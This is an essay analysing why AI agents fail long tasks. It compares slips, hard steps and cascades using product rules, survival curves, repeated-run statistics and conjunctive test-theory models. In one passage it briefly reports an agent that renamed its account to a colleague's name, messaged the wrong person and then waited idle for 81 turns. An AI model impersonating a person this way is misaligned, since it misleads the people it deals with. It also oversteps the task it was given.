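# Do AI agents fail long tasks through many small slips or a few hard steps?

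## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the output, editing a file or querying a database, until it submits a result or uses up its budget. Agents complete short tasks more often than long ones, and there are several possible reasons. A long task gives the agent more chances to make a rare slip. It is also more likely to include a step the agent can hardly do. And an early error may cause later ones. Each of these would lower the success rate as tasks get longer, so the decline alone does not show which is responsible, and the remedies differ.

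### Agents, runs and steps

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its tools, manages how much of the history it sees and executes the actions it picks. The research organisation METR chooses a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before running the test, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. A success rate therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

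A run, or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into steps, and each step into a thought, an action and the observation the environment returns. Its runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and 33 on TerminalBench, where they work at a command line. The longest runs have 200 steps. Two runs of the same task usually differ, because the model picks its words partly at random. An agent therefore has a probability of success on each task, which we can estimate by running the agent on that task several times.

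Other studies use "step" for something smaller. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a step is one dictionary lookup and one addition. Comparing error rates per step across studies means little without checking what each study counts as a step.

### The product rule and the hazard

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that every one of them must be right, and that the agent cannot undo an error. Write $p_i$ for the probability that it gets step $i$ right, given that it got all the earlier steps right. Its chance of completing the task is then the product

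$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n .$$

If every step has the same chance $p$ of success, the formula becomes $p^n$. Sinha and colleagues use it to find the number of steps an agent can do before its chance of a clean run drops to $s$, which is $H = \ln s / \ln p$. For $s = 0.5$, an agent that gets 99% of steps right lasts 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right lasts 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the agent handle a task about ten times as long. This version assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an intuition, and their experiments go against the assumption of constant accuracy.

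The hazard at a step is the probability of failing there, given no failure before it, which in the notation above is $1 - p_i$. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a hazard of 1 in 1,000 to illustrate that a low error rate can still ruin a long task. Its example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and an agent with that hazard makes them all without an error 36% of the time. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, and the agent has almost no chance of making them all without an error.

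The hazard need not be constant, and measuring it requires knowing where each run first went wrong. *Prefix Executability* (2026) plots a survival curve that shows, for each depth $k$, the share of all runs that get through their first $k$ tool calls without an invalid one. A steep drop at some depth can indicate a high hazard there, but it can also mean that many runs ended before that depth. The paper therefore adds a second curve that counts only runs long enough to reach each depth.

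### Time horizons and repeated runs

Most benchmarks record only whether a run succeeded. The best-known measure based on these records is the time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human would take to do the task.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, from choices that take a second to software projects of up to 30 hours, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate where no human time exists. Each agent then made about eight runs at each task, and the authors fitted a logistic curve to the results:

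$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each agent. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's o3, $h$ was about 110 minutes. Horizons have since grown so much that METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

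A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish faster than people do. A minute of human work is also not the same as a step of an agent's run, though Toby Ord's constant-hazard model offers one way to connect them by assigning the same risk of failure to every human minute. METR wants coherent tasks that can't be trivially split among many workers, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would not count as a thousand-hour task.

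"Succeeds 50% of the time" is also ambiguous. The agent may solve every task in half of its runs, or it may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these cases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for this purpose in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that $k$ independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. On shop requests, OpenAI's gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

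Yao and colleagues rightly present that drop as a sign of fragility. But if every request had had the same 61% chance of success, gpt-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, so the requests varied widely in difficulty for gpt-4o, and it handled some of them almost every time.

### Three accounts of failure

On the first account, agents fail through slips, which are errors on steps that they nearly always get right. The hazard is low at every step, and agents fail because long tasks have many steps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, provides weak evidence for this account. For each step that a model left out in a failed run, the researchers checked whether the same model had carried it out in either of two other runs of the same task. It had done so in 44% to 89% of cases,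 depending on the model. So the models could often do the steps they omitted, which is consistent with slips but also with steps that a model gets right about half the time.

On the second account, most of the hazard lies in a few hard steps, where a given agent is far more likely to make an error than at other steps in the task. Evidence for this account must show that different runs of the same task go wrong at the same place. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that the turning point of a failed run typically lies within a window of two to four steps, in which the agent enters a loop or a branch from which it cannot return. This finding does not favour the hard-step account, because a run that fails through a random slip also goes wrong at one particular place.

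The third account is the cascade, in which one error leads to others. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes agents whose early, short-sighted choices grow into failures from which they rarely recover. In the software-engineering runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference probably comes from one error producing the next, but some could arise because certain tasks, or stretches of tasks, are hard throughout, so wrong steps are common there without causing one another. The cascade account also leaves open whether the first error comes from a slip or a hard step.

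An agent can make an error and still complete the task, for example by introducing a bug, seeing a test fail and fixing it. Rahman and colleagues say that a run recovers when it contains a mistake and still solves the task, and by that measure 30.5% of runs with a first mistake recovered. This complicates the product rule, which treats every error as fatal. Recovery is also why cascades matter. Further errors make no difference to the outcome of a run that the first error has already lost, so cascades lower the success rate only when they prevent a recovery that was still possible.

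### Three agents that succeed half the time

Three imaginary agents show how much a success rate can hide. None of them recovers from errors.

Agent A has tasks of 100 steps and gets each step right with probability 0.9931, so it completes a task with probability $0.9931^{100} \approx 0.50$. Agent B also has tasks of 100 steps, but it gets 99 of them right with probability 0.9999 each and the remaining one with probability 0.505, so it completes a task with probability $0.9999^{99} \times 0.505 \approx 0.50$. Agent C always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, because each task in that second half contains one step it cannot do.

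| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One run succeeds after a tenfold cut in the slip rate | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| One run succeeds if a person does the worst step | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Two runs of one task both succeed | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| At least one of five runs of one task succeeds | 97% | 97% | 50% |

Lowering the general error rate greatly improves A's success rate but raises B's by less than half a percentage point. B would benefit more from training on the one skill its hard step needs, or from a check at that step. A check at a single step would be almost useless for A, which is equally likely to fail at each of its hundred steps. Retrying works well for both A and B if someone can recognise a successful run, but it does nothing for C, which needs the missing skill or outside help. If A could repair three in ten of its slips,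 it would succeed 62% of the time while slipping just as often.

Repeated runs can distinguish C from the others, but to tell A from B one has to check the step at which each failure began. About 98% or 99% of B's failures begin at the same step, whereas no single step accounts for more than 1.4% of A's.

Real agents fall somewhere between these types. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them not once.

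Two models with nearly the same success rate can also be far apart on this scale. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 in every run and 31 in none. Astra is therefore much closer to agent C than Kimi-K3 is, and retrying helps it less.

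Such counts depend partly on how many times each task was run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents in which 59% of tasks stayed unsolved, points out that an agent that solves a task in one run out of ten still has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row. Even a task that an agent almost never solves does not necessarily contain an impossible step. At agent A's slip rate, an agent would complete a 1,000-step task about once in a thousand runs. A set of tasks with very unequal numbers of steps could therefore produce something like agent C's pattern from slips alone.

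### What each kind of evidence observes

Researchers can use probability theory to work out, without any observations, what success rates would follow if the steps were unequal, and so what to look for in the other kinds of evidence. Test theory, the statistics of exams, starts from data on which people or AI models answer which items correctly. Some of its statistical models assume that a correct answer requires every one of several skills. Safety engineers have long estimated how often a human operator gets each step of a procedure wrong.

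In controlled experiments, the researchers know the right answer at every step, so they can see each error when it occurs. Sinha and colleagues gave models long runs of easy steps and planted errors in the history to test whether more would follow. *LEAD* (2026) gave the model puzzles and the optimal strategy, and in one condition had it make each move in isolation, with no history that could mislead it. The drawback of this control is that the tasks are artificial.

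Benchmark statistics come from more realistic work but show only the outcomes of whole runs, along with the length and other properties of the tasks. Labelled traces show where a person or a model, reading a run afterwards, places the first mistake. Restarts use measurement instead of a reader's judgment. Shen and colleagues return an agent to an intermediate state of a failed run, let it continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. They call the probability of success from that state the prefix value. For coding agents, one candidate for the hard step is finding the code that must change, and researchers can check separately whether the agent found it and whether it then fixed the fault. Finally, in interventions, researchers add checks, samples or human attention at the steps where the agent seems uncertain and see whether more runs succeed.

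## What the arithmetic of unequal steps predicts

The product rule is easier to read as a sum. Call $h_i = -\ln p_i$ the risk of step $i$. Then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n = e^{-(h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n)} .$$

When a step seldom goes wrong, its risk is almost equal to its hazard. A step with a 1% chance of error has a risk of 0.01005. The gap widens as the hazard rises, with a risk of 0.69 for a step that fails half the time and an infinite risk for a step the agent cannot do at all. Because risks add up, each step has a definite share of the total. Agent B's hard step contributes 98.6% of its total risk of 0.693, while each of agent A's hundred steps contributes 1% of agent A's total.

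None of this requires the steps to be independent, because each $p_i$ is already conditional on the agent having got the earlier steps right. Estimating the $p_i$ from other data adds assumptions, such as when someone uses one average error rate for all steps or the success rates of steps tried one at a time.

### Unequal steps make success less likely

Suppose we know only a task's average step success, $\bar p$. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

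$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n} \le \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{n} = \bar p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P \le \bar p^{\,n},$$

with equality only when all the steps are equal. To prove it, take one step above the average and one below. Move one of them to the average and shift the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sum stays the same, but the two values are now closer together, so their product is larger. (For two steps, $(\bar p + d)(\bar p - d) = \bar p^2 - d^2$.) After at most $n-1$ such moves all the steps are equal, and the product has grown each time.

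Ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 give an overall success rate of 0.349. Five steps at 1.0 and five at 0.8 have the same average but give 0.328. Nine perfect steps and one impossible step also average 0.9, but give a success rate of 0.

An agent that averages one error per ten-step task completes the task most often when all ten steps are equally hard. A result extended in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) helps explain why. For a fixed expected number of successes in independent trials, the actual number varies most when every trial has the same probability of success. Equal steps therefore concentrate the errors in some runs and leave more runs with none, and the agent completes the task only in runs with none. If one step is impossible and the other nine never fail, every run has exactly one error, so the agent never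 completes the task.

### Hard steps at random places leave the curve exponential

The inequality compares tasks with the same average step. Real tasks also differ in how many hard steps they happen to contain, and that cancels the effect exactly if the hard steps fall at random. Let each $p_i$ be an independent draw from some distribution with mean $\bar p$. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the success rate over many tasks of $n$ steps is

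$$E[P] = E[p_1] \times E[p_2] \times \cdots \times E[p_n] = \bar p^{\,n} .$$

If a coin toss sets the success rate of each of ten steps to 1.0 or 0.8, the average success rate over tasks is 0.349 again. A task with exactly five hard steps has a success rate of 0.328. The average over tasks is higher because having two fewer hard steps raises the success rate more than having two extra lowers it. For example, tasks with three hard steps have a success rate of 0.51 and tasks with seven have a success rate of 0.21, which average to 0.36.

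The extreme case is an agent that passes every step below a difficulty threshold and fails every step above it. If a share $F$ of all steps lies below the threshold, the agent solves a share $F^n$ of the tasks with $n$ steps. At $F = 0.99$ it solves half of the 69-step tasks, as does an agent with a 1% slip rate. The success rate falls with task length in the same way for both agents, although the threshold agent either always solves a given task or never does.

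*A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) makes this case for METR's tasks. Sourbut treats a task as a set of requirements drawn from a large pool, some of which the agent cannot yet meet. A longer task has more requirements, so it is more likely to include one the agent cannot meet. The hazard is the share of such requirements in the pool. If that share is 2%, the agent can meet every requirement of a 50-requirement task with a probability of 36%. Sourbut allows that the agent meets some borderline requirements only sometimes.

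In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that an exponential curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. That inference is reasonable, but the fit doesn't show how the risk is spread over the subtasks, because slips and insurmountable steps at random places both produce an exponential curve.

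Repeated runs do provide that information. If step success probabilities are drawn independently, the probability that $k$ runs of the same $n$-step task all succeed is $(E[p^k])^n$. At a task length where single runs succeed half the time, two runs both succeed 25% of the time if all steps are equally hard, as for agent A, and 50% if failures come only from impossible steps, as for agent C. The figure is 35% if most steps are certain to succeed and a few have a 50% chance. Milder inequality is much harder to detect. In the example with steps at 1.0 and 0.8, two runs both succeed 13.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for ten equal steps.

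### Difficulty shared by a whole task bends the curve

The exponential depends on the draws being independent. Suppose instead that half of all tasks are easy throughout, with a success probability of 0.99 at every step, and the other half are difficult throughout, with 0.9. The overall success rate is

$$S(n) = \tfrac12 \times 0.99^n + \tfrac12 \times 0.9^n ,$$

which is 0.626 at 10 steps (0.904 for the easy half and 0.349 for the difficult half) and 0.305 at 50 steps. Someone who saw only the 10-step result and fitted a single rate would get 0.954 a step and predict 0.097 at 50 steps, less than a third of the true figure.

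The curve flattens because runs on difficult tasks tend to fail early, not because the agent becomes more careful. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. Among runs that survive ten steps, 72% are on easy tasks, and the average hazard is 3.5%. After fifty steps, more than 99% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average hazard is 1.1%.

Statisticians have known for decades that a group's failure rate can fall over time even when each member's rate is constant. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This can happen without any of them reforming if there are two groups, each with a constant rate, because the group with the higher rate leaves the sample sooner. If one group never reoffends, the survival curve levels off above zero. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed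 Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000) reports the same pattern in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. The pooled failure rate seemed to fall with time, but the failures of each aircraft separately fitted a constant rate.

Ord raised this possibility for AI agents in a footnote to his 2025 essay. He now thinks their hazards probably do decline over a task (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Shared difficulty would produce that pattern, but it is not evidence for hard steps over slips. In the two-class example, every step within a task is equally risky, so the agent fails only through slips.

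In theory, comparing repeated runs with longer tasks can distinguish many small slips from a few hard steps. If all the steps of a task are equally risky, running it twice is like running a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The chance that two runs of an $n$-step task both succeed then equals the single-run success rate at $2n$ steps, however much tasks differ from each other. If the risk is instead concentrated in scattered hard steps, two runs both succeed more often than one run succeeds at double the length, because the second run meets the same hard steps again while the second half of a longer task has new ones. The comparison requires the same mixture of tasks at both lengths, which few benchmarks can guarantee.

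The curve also flattens if the number of hard steps grows more slowly than the task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose this for the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model writes:

$$P \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k} .$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with a high error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest have an error rate near zero. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, success still falls exponentially with $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, success falls as a power of $n$, and if $k$ stops growing, success stops falling. The slower decline therefore comes entirely from the assumption about $k$, not from the inequality between tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark. The same idea could apply to an agent's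 steps, since long tasks may contain more repetition, as Sourbut notes.

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make the success rate fall more slowly than an exponential. A faster fall needs another explanation, such as longer tasks having harder steps, or errors becoming more likely as the history grows. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Exponential decay would give $0.758^4 = 33.0\%$ on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper suggests that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has made a wrong call tends to persist in it.

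That explanation is doubtful, since clustering makes error-free runs more common for a given number of errors. Rahman and colleagues found such clustering in software engineering and also in computer-use runs, where a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. An agent with their software-engineering rates would get about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would be error-free, compared with 43% when they cluster. Persistent errors can still prevent recovery, but if the agent recovers from a fixed share $r$ of its errors, the hazard $e$ becomes $e(1-r)$ and the curve remains exponential. For success to fall faster than that, recovery has to become rarer on longer tasks. The faster drop isn't general either. The paper's ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, while a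 constant hazard would predict 34%, the fourth power of 76.3%. Averaging over unequal models accounts for part of that gap.

### Task length as a difficulty rating

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative to Ord's model by treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, gives each contestant a positive strength, and a contestant of strength $a$ beats one of strength $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. Hilton's intuition is that a task is roughly as hard as its hardest subtask, and a longer task is more likely to contain a particularly hard one.

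His toy version goes as follows. The task draws $n_T$ random numbers, the agent draws $n_M$ numbers from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, so

$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T} = \sigma(\ln n_M - \ln n_T) .$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the human working time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, Hilton's formula becomes $P = h/(h+t)$. This is METR's logistic curve with its slope $\beta$ fixed at 1, and it falls much more slowly than Ord's exponential. At four times the 50% horizon, Hilton's formula gives a 20% success rate and Ord's gives 6%. At nine times the horizon, they give 10% and 0.2%. Hilton's formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.25 of the 50% horizon, and Ord's puts it at 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon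 of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, though Ord considers his own prediction within the margin of error.

Hilton tested the predicted slope with METR's code. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86, and the slope for humans was 0.56. He attributes the shortfall from his prediction to noise in the task lengths, which would flatten the curve. An exponential is as steep at its midpoint as a logistic curve with a slope of 1.39, so the measured slopes are closer to Hilton's prediction, although noise would flatten an exponential too.

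A better fit for Hilton's curve would not support the hardest-subtask intuition, however. Suppose the agent's best number exceeds a share $u$ of the distribution. All of the task's numbers then lie below it with probability $u^{n_T}$, which is the threshold agent's exponential with $u$ in place of $F$. What bends the curve is that $u$ varies from one contest to the next while staying the same for every subtask within a contest:

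$$\int_0^1 u^{n_T} \, n_M u^{n_M - 1} \, du = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T} .$$

So Hilton's model is another mixture of exponentials, but with a shared ability instead of the two-class example's shared difficulty. It doesn't specify whether repeated runs use the same numbers. At the 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 25% of the time if the agent's and the task's numbers are both redrawn for every run, 33% if only the agent's is redrawn, and 50% if neither is.

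In a comment on Hilton's post, Ord suggested that it would be more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one by one, each with its own random $p_i$, but he was not sure what curve that would produce. If the $p_i$ are independent, the curve is the exponential he started with. Hilton grants that his model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. These failures can matter a great deal. If a task has five steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success, counting only the hardest step gives 80% success, while counting all five gives 33%. Hilton thinks an ideal model would include both the number of subtasks and their difficulty, but that the data are too noisy to fit one.

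### How the steps are cut

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the product rule by having agents attempt subtasks on simulated web services, both singly and in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the rule predicts that it would pass $0.949^{20} \approx 35\%$ of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across 19 models and nine of the simulated environments, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

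The paper concludes that failures are correlated and do not multiply, but it also gives a simpler reason why the product rule does not fit. The rule assumes that every step must be right, whereas the grader of a chain checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on. An agent can therefore pass despite an error that would have failed a single subtask. Twenty subtasks in a chain also appear to be less work than twenty separate tasks, since agents that brought the system to the correct final state but gave a wrong answer had typically made only 16 tool calls. Those wrong answers look more like a hard step, because two of the nine environments account for 167 of the 219 failures on the longest chains, all of them in runs where only the final answer was wrong.

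The repeated runs in *APIFlow-Bench* offer a test of Sourbut's insurmountable-subtask argument. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of single attempts and passed 42.2% of tasks on all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 15%. The strongest models' pass rates were only two to four percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed, so they pass nearly every task always or never. The argument predicts this pattern, but some steps may be impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Every model failed the same 18 of the 226 chains on every attempt, and the graders for those chains check steps that the instructions do not mention. Those 18 chains make up about a third of gpt-5.5's failures. METR's GPT-5 agent fits the argument less well, because it had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon.

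Whether an agent has a hard step depends on how the task is divided into steps, although the division doesn't change the total risk. If agent A's hundred equal steps are grouped into one block of 70 and three blocks of 10, the long block succeeds 62% of the time and each short block 93%, so an agent that fails only through small slips seems to have a hard step. If agent B's hard step is split into a hundred smaller decisions with equal risk, each succeeds 99.3% of the time, and B's failures there look like small slips.

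Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that no single count of steps defines a long task. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting. Counting every action gives 98 steps, very few of which decided the outcome, while counting only changes to outside systems gives two, both of them wrong. They also point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so the length of a run is partly a result of its errors.

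Ord's model assigns risk to human working time, so the total risk is the same whether an hour of work is treated as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. But a claim that an agent faces a hard step is meaningful only for a stated way of dividing the task, and researchers should choose that division before they see where the runs fail.

The table shows what each account predicts for tasks on which a single run succeeds half the time. The word "better" in the last column needs care because *LEAD* found that the hard steps in its puzzles often differed between models. An agent may therefore get past a hard step by switching to a model that is no better overall.

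| Account | Success on tasks twice as long | Two runs of one task both succeed | At least one of five runs succeeds | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slips | 25% | 25% | 97% | Every task becomes somewhat more likely to succeed |
| Scattered hard steps, each at even odds | 25% | 35% | 84% | Large gains on tasks whose hard steps the model has learned, none on the rest |
| Scattered impossible steps | 25% | 50% | 50% | Some tasks switch from never to always |
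| Slips, with half of tasks at 0.99 a step and half at 0.9 | 37% | 37% | 80% | At this length, the difficult half gains most |
| Length as a difficulty rating (Hilton) | 33% | 25% to 50% | 50% to 97% | Doubling $n_M$ raises success to 67% |
| Cascades | 25%, or less if recovery becomes rarer | 25% if slips start them, up to 50% if hard steps do | 97% if slips start them, down to 50% if hard steps do | Success can rise through better recovery, with as many first errors as before |

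## Test-theory models in which every component must succeed

Hilton's formula, $P = \sigma(\ln n_M - \ln n_T)$, has the same form as the Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams. The Rasch model is the simplest case of item response theory, which gives the probability that a test-taker of a certain ability solves an item (one question or problem) of a certain difficulty. If test-taker $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and item $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, then

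$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j) .$$

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big) .$$

Statisticians estimate all these numbers together from a table of who solved what. Kwa and colleagues instead used human working time as a proxy for difficulty to predict how well an agent would do.

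Both formulas treat an item as a single unit. An item with several parts needs a rule for combining them, and test theorists have tried both addition and multiplication.

### Adding difficulties or multiplying probabilities

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model (1973) keeps the Rasch formula but builds each item's difficulty from its features:

$$b_j = c + q_{j1}\eta_1 + q_{j2}\eta_2 + \cdots$$

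Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $j$, $\eta_k$ is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds (negative if the feature makes the item easier), and $c$ is a constant. *Information structure for geometric analogies* (Whitely and Schneider, 1981) applied this model to analogies between figures and found that distorting a figure and displacing it had opposite effects on difficulty. If each transformation only added a step that had to succeed, neither could have made an item easier.

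Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, multiplied probabilities instead in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* (1980). Each component has its own difficulty, and each test-taker has a separate ability for it:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}) \times \cdots$$

This is the product rule with a Rasch model for each factor. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, justify the product on the grounds that a later stage needs correct results from the earlier ones, so great skill at the later stage cannot make up for a failure before it. Test theorists call such a model noncompensatory or conjunctive, as opposed to a compensatory model, in which strength in one ability offsets weakness in another.

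The table compares the two rules for a test-taker with ability 1 on both components. The additive column uses a Rasch model with the summed difficulty.

| Component difficulties | Sum | Additive model | Conjunctive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| −4 and 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the test-taker passes the easy component with probability 0.953 and the hard one with probability 0.269. With equal abilities and a fixed sum of difficulties, the product of the two probabilities is largest when the components are equally difficult, because $\ln \sigma$ is concave. Unequal difficulty therefore lowers the chance of success, as it did when the average probability was fixed.

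### When the hardest component sets the result

A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, and it is close to that factor when the others are near 1. The second item in the table has a success rate of 25.6%, compared with 26.9% for its hard component alone. One more unit of ability on the easy component would raise success only to 26.4%, while one more unit on the hard component would raise it to 47.6%. A compensatory model that weights the two abilities equally predicts the same gain from either.

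The approximation fails when the components are similar, as in the first item, where each succeeds 73% of the time but both succeed together only 53% of the time. It also fails when there are many easy components. If each easy component succeeds 95.3% of the time, adding ten of them to the hard one lowers the overall success rate to 17%, and adding fifty lowers it to 2.4%. When there are 28 or more easy components, they together account for more of the total risk than the hard one.

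Which component is hardest also depends on who takes the test. Someone with ability −1 on a component of difficulty −2 and ability 4 on a component of difficulty 2 passes the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.88.

### Skills that a test-taker has or lacks

Another conjunctive model, DINA (deterministic inputs, noisy "and" gate), replaces graded abilities with skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test for students, uses it. A table called the Q-matrix lists which skills each item needs. The probability of a correct answer is then

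$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - s_j & \text{if test-taker } i \text{ has every skill that item } j \text{ needs,} \\ g_j & \text{if any of those skills is missing.} \end{cases}$$

The slipping parameter $s_j$ is the chance of failing the item despite having all the skills it requires. The guessing parameter $g_j$ is the chance of solving it while lacking at least one of those skills, and it is the same whether someone lacks one or five.

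DINA's slipping parameter covers a whole item, so it can be large even when slips on single steps are rare. If an agent has every skill for a 100-step task but errs on 0.5% of steps, with no recovery, the slipping parameter is 39%.

When applied to agents, DINA allows for both kinds of failure, since a missing skill makes a step impossible and $s_j$ accounts for slips. Exam candidates usually answer each item once, so psychologists must infer slips from patterns across items and people. An agent can repeat a task with no memory of its earlier attempts, and this repetition helps distinguish missing skills from slips, just as it distinguished agent C from agent A.

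### Why researchers had to test the components separately

Whitely first had people answer ordinary verbal analogies. Some time later, the same people did two subtasks based on the same items. In the first, they saw the analogy without answer options and had to state its rule. In the second, they received the correct rule and had to choose the right option. Supplying the rule kept failures in the first subtask from carrying over, so the second subtask measured only the second component, $p_2$ in the product rule.

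If researchers also have results for the whole item, they can test the conjunctive rule, which says that people solve the item exactly when they pass both subtasks. Embretson and Yang describe two further parameters: the chance of solving the item after passing both subtasks, and the chance of solving it after failing at least one. Under the strict rule, the first is 1 and the second is 0.

Another study they describe split vocabulary questions into two components, thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it fits. The two-component model fitted the answers well, and success depended far more on thinking of the synonym than on judging it.

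Final answers alone often cannot show how success rates differ between components. A 25% success rate may come from two components at 50% each, or from one at 25% and one at 100%. In the first case, perfecting either component would raise overall success to 50%. In the second, perfecting the weaker component would raise it to 100%, while working on the other would leave it at 25%. To distinguish these cases using only final answers, researchers need test-takers whose strengths differ between components, and items whose difficulty also differs between components.

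Embretson and Yang simulated such conditions with 2,000 test-takers whose two abilities were unrelated and 15 items chosen to differ in which component was harder. Ability estimates based on both component results and final answers correlated at about 0.93 with the true abilities. Estimates based on final answers alone correlated at about 0.82, and each also partly reflected the other ability. This is close to a best case, because the data were generated by the same two-component model used to estimate the abilities. In a study of abstract reasoning, Embretson did separate working memory from general control processes using final answers alone, but she could rely on earlier research into which puzzle features burdened memory.

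AI models may have less of the variety in abilities that this method needs. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may account for most of their performance, because they are all trained to predict internet text. If all abilities rise together from one model to the next, it is hard to tell from final scores which component held an agent back.

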